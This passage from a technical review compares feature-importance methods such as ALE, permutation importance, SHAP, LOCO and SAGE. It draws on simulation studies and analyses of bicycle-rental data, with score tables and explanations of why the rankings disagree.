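where s is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest at X₃ = 0.5. The coefficients give each of the four terms the same variance, 4/3. All features are uniform between 0 and 1. X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₂ and 0.2 with X₁, and a fourth feature, X₄, has no effect. Zhu and Apley drew 10,000 rows and trained a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest. All three had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, close to the best that the noise allows.

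Because the terms have equal variances, Zhu and Apley expect equal main-effect scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃. X₁ and X₂ should have equal total scores, higher than that of X₃, because only they interact. The table compares estimates with the exact values for the true function. All scores are shown as square roots, with the permutation scores halved before the root is taken. The ALE score is the path-based version that joins rows with similar values on the other features.

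| Score | Model | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based ALE | Exact | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Path-based ALE | Neural network | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Path-based ALE | Boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Path-based ALE | Random forest | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Permutation | Exact | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Permutation | Neural network | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
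| Permutation | Boosted trees | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| Permutation | Random forest | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 0.11 |
| Marginal SHAP | Exact | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | Neural network | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Marginal SHAP | Boosted trees | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| Marginal SHAP | Random forest | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

For the neural network, all three scores are close to their exact values. The ALE scores are also close for the tree models, and the main-effect ALE scores of X₁, X₂ and X₃ lie between 1.14 and 1.22 in every model. In the tree models, permutation importance underestimates the importance of X₂ and overestimates that of X₃, and in the forest it ranks X₃ above X₂. SHAP ranks X₃ above X₂ in both tree models, and in the forest it also ranks X₃ above X₁.

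SHAP's ranking reverses sooner partly because its exact scores are closer together. SHAP includes only a quarter of the interaction's variance, so the scores of X₁ and X₂ are 12 percent above that of X₃, compared with 41 percent for permutation importance.

The errors probably come from extrapolation. Zhu and Apley also tested the models on new rows with independent features, which fill the empty corners of the X₂–X₃ plane. The boosted trees, and especially the forest, predicted these rows much less accurately than the network did, a weakness that cross-validation could not reveal.

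The ALE scores, too, have a weakness in these models. Quantile paths raised the forest's scores to 2.17 for X₁ and to 0.21 for the useless X₄.

Split-based scores favour X₃ most strongly. It receives 62 percent of the total in the boosted trees and 51 percent in the forest, while X₂ receives 13 and 22 percent. This is probably because the trees split on X₃ first. A first split near X₃ = 0.5 uses the steep part of the S-shaped curve and, because X₂ and X₃ are correlated, also captures much of the effect of X₂. The score counts the whole reduction in error towards X₃.

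The forest's out-of-bag permutation scores are 610 for X₁, 72 for X₃ and 58 for X₂. The exact rise in squared error for X₁ is only 5.3, so the randomForest package probably divided the scores by their standard errors, as it does by default. Trees differ in how much of a shared effect they attribute to X₂ and how much to X₃, which would increase the standard errors for both features and lower their scaled scores.

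Zhu and Apley proposed the ALE scores, and their own criteria determine the correct ranking in this comparison. One criterion is that the score of a feature with an additive effect should equal the variance of its own term, whatever its correlations. An analyst interested in unique information would expect a different ranking. The other features explain roughly 85 percent of the variance of X₂ and of X₃, so the total index would put X₁ far above both. Zhu and Apley left conditional permutation importance and conditional SHAP out of the simulation because they consider them inappropriate as importance scores. The results come from a single dataset, which they describe as typical.

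### Hourly bicycle rentals

Zhu and Apley also analysed hourly Capital Bikeshare rentals from 2011 and 2012, whereas Molnar used daily records. Their data have 17,333 rows after cleaning. They trained a neural network on ten features to predict the logarithm of the hourly count. Its cross-validated R² was about 0.93 after they converted the predictions back to counts. The table again shows the square roots of the scores, with the permutation scores halved first.

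| Feature | ALE, main effect | ALE, path-based | Permutation | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.23 | 1.98 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Working day | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Feeling temperature | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Quarter | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Holiday | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Month | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Day of the week | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
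| Humidity | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Wind speed | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Weather situation | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The hour ranks first on every score by a wide margin. The working day ranks second by permutation importance and path-based ALE, fourth by SHAP, and fifth by its main effect, which hides most of its influence by averaging over all hours. Second-order ALE plots show that rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours on working days, and that these peaks disappear on weekends and holidays.

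The working day ranks fourth on SHAP because of the same rule that produced the tie in Model A. Squaring its permutation score of 0.47 gives a total variance of about 0.23, of which the main effect accounts for less than 0.01. If the remaining 0.22 came from two-feature interactions, a quarter of it would count toward SHAP, and the predicted SHAP score would be 0.25, compared with the estimated 0.24.

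For the hour, the path-based ALE score of 1.98 is well above the permutation score of 1.32, although the two scores agree in the exact examples. The way the paths cross may explain the gap. The ALE score is the variance of all the curves' heights after the curves are shifted to meet at one point, so it includes differences between their average heights. Permutation importance compares each row with itself, which removes such differences. A working-day curve and a weekend curve that meet at one hour usually have different averages over the day. The path-based score can therefore exceed the total index even when the features are independent and the model is smooth.

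The methods differed far more in computing time than in their rankings. On a laptop, the main-effect and quantile-path ALE scores took less than a second per feature, and the version that joins similar rows took two to three seconds. Permutation importance with 50 shuffles took ten seconds to a minute, and SHAP took 12 to 40 minutes.

The difference in computing time between ALE and permutation importance depends mostly on the number of shuffles. With five shuffles, the default in scikit-learn and iml, permutation importance would take about a tenth of the time and roughly match ALE. SHAP would still be much slower, because the approximation Zhu and Apley used needs 200 predictions per row for each feature, while ALE needs two. For tree models, TreeSHAP would narrow this difference.

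### Scores with the same target quantity

Reyero Lobo and colleagues group twelve methods by what they estimate and test whether methods in the same group agree. Their simulation has 5,000 rows and ten normal features, numbered from zero. Neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.6, which fades with distance. The outcome is

X₀ + 2·X₁ − X₄² + X₇·X₈.

The exact scores for this function show what the methods should find. X₈ scores the same as X₇ in the first two rows of the table and 0.69 in the third.

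| Target quantity | X₀ | X₁ | X₂ | X₄ | X₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.64 | 1.88 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.47 |
| Half of permutation importance | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.36 |
| First-order index | 4.84 | 6.76 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 0.63 |

The rankings differ even with a perfect model. The total index ranks X₀ above X₇, but permutation importance reverses their order. The first-order index ranks the unused X₂ above X₄ because X₂ is correlated with X₁, the variable with the largest effect.

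Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained gradient boosting models and repeated the experiment at least 50 times. The models had an R² of 0.99, according to Reyero Lobo's 2025 talk, *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance*. For X₀, the six methods that target the total index gave similar values, whether they refitted the model, replaced feature values or averaged predictions. For X₂, only LOCI and two scores based on SAGE with conditional sampling were clearly above zero. The pattern held for sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. With a less accurate random forest, LOCI gave negative scores to some useful features.

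Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested whether ordinary permutation importance gives useless features scores near zero. They used eight simulated problems, with up to 100 features and correlations up to 0.9, and as many as 14 kinds of model. The average score of the useless features was close to zero in almost all cases. With neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, useless features had small positive scores in some highly correlated settings, but these were far below the scores of useful features.

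An average over all useless features can hide a few high scores, however, such as those in Bénard and colleagues' forests with 200 features.

### The year in the bicycle data

The results of the two bicycle studies appear to conflict on the importance of the year. Reyero Lobo and colleagues find it unimportant. In Zhu and Apley's study, the quarter feature is numbered from 1 to 8 across both years, so it also identifies the year, and it ranks among the top four features on every score in their table.

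The studies seem to use different versions of the data. Effector's *Bike-Sharing Dataset*, a documentation page for a Python library, describes hourly and daily counts for the same two years. Zhu and Apley used the hourly counts. Reyero Lobo and colleagues follow Ewald and colleagues, whose data have 731 daily rows and 12 features. The plots in Reyero Lobo's talk also suggest daily data, because they show no feature for the hour and the model's R² of 0.89 would be hard to reach on hourly counts without one.

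An additional feature explains the contradiction better than the time scale does. Ewald and colleagues' data include the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. If Reyero Lobo and colleagues' model used this day count, a score of zero for the year would mean only that the year adds no information beyond the day count, and rentals could still have changed greatly from 2011 to 2012. Zhu and Apley's network had no such substitute for the quarter, its only feature that could distinguish the two years.

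This explanation is plausible but not certain. Reyero Lobo's plot of all features includes the year but not the day count, and it is unclear from the slides whether the model used the day count. If it did, the data would violate the assumption in Reyero Lobo and colleagues' theory that no feature is an exact function of the others.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the year may matter even though permutation importance and the total-index methods give it scores near zero in four kinds of model. They therefore added an artificial feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features but contained no information of its own. Permutation importance gave this feature a score of zero, while SAGE with conditional sampling generally did not. LOCO scores were also often nonzero, because the refitted models varied so much. The experiment supports their claim about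 which methods filter out useless features, but it does not show whether the year is useless.

Another analysis of the hourly data suggests that the year can matter. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou trained a random forest on 14 features and compared out-of-bag permutation importance with permute-and-relearn, which fits a new model after shuffling a column. Temperature ranked high on out-of-bag importance but low on permute-and-relearn, probably because the season, the month and other weather readings can largely replace it. They warn that an analyst who screened features by out-of-bag importance might keep temperature instead of the year, which could harm later analysis.

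Ewald and colleagues report a similar disagreement for the daily data, using a random forest with a test R² of 0.90. Permutation importance and LOCO both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the day count among the six most important features, but in different orders.

### Tests, software and a medical application

The choice of score can also change which features appear statistically significant. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) present *xplainfi*, an R package that implements many existing scores, so they have less reason to favour one than the inventor of a score would. Their main example has 5,000 rows, and the outcome is 2·X₁ + X₃ plus slight noise. X₂ and X₄ do not affect the outcome, but X₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, while X₄ is independent.

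| Score, from a random forest | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 6.67 | 0.15 | 1.82 | 0.00002 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 3.06 | 0.004 | 1.87 | 0.0001 |

Conditional sampling reduces X₁'s lead over X₃ from a factor of 3.7 to 1.6, but X₁ still ranks first because the correlation is below Model B's threshold of 0.87.

The test results differ more sharply. The test for conditional permutation importance gave no significant evidence that either useless feature was important, with p-values of 0.11 for X₂ and 0.40 for X₄. In a LOCO test with the same type of forest, both were significant, with p-values of about 2·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻³³.

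The forest's settings are a likely cause. By default, the package ranger samples two candidate features at each split when there are four features, but only one when there are three. Removing any feature, even a useless one, can therefore make the refitted forest less accurate. The LOCO test detects a real difference between the two forests, but it comes from the settings, not from information in X₄. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the number of candidates or by using permute-and-relearn.

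Paillard and colleagues compared SAGE with conditional permutation importance on simulated data similar to medical images, with 400 rows and 124 features in five correlated blocks. They report that SAGE could not distinguish useful features from useless ones correlated with them and took far longer to compute. Their own hierarchical method controlled the chance of any false discovery and detected useful features about as well as testing each feature separately.

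The true importance of features in real data is unknown, so Paillard and colleagues chose two problems that researchers had already studied extensively. These were Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and the change in brain waves when people open their eyes. They then checked whether the selected features were biologically plausible. This check is reasonable for testing a method, but using it to choose a method for a new problem is risky. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners chose among explanation methods mostly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition. In the hourly bicycle data, an analyst who expected temperature to matter could have found support in the out-of-bag scores, even though the forest predicted almost as well when refitted without temperature.
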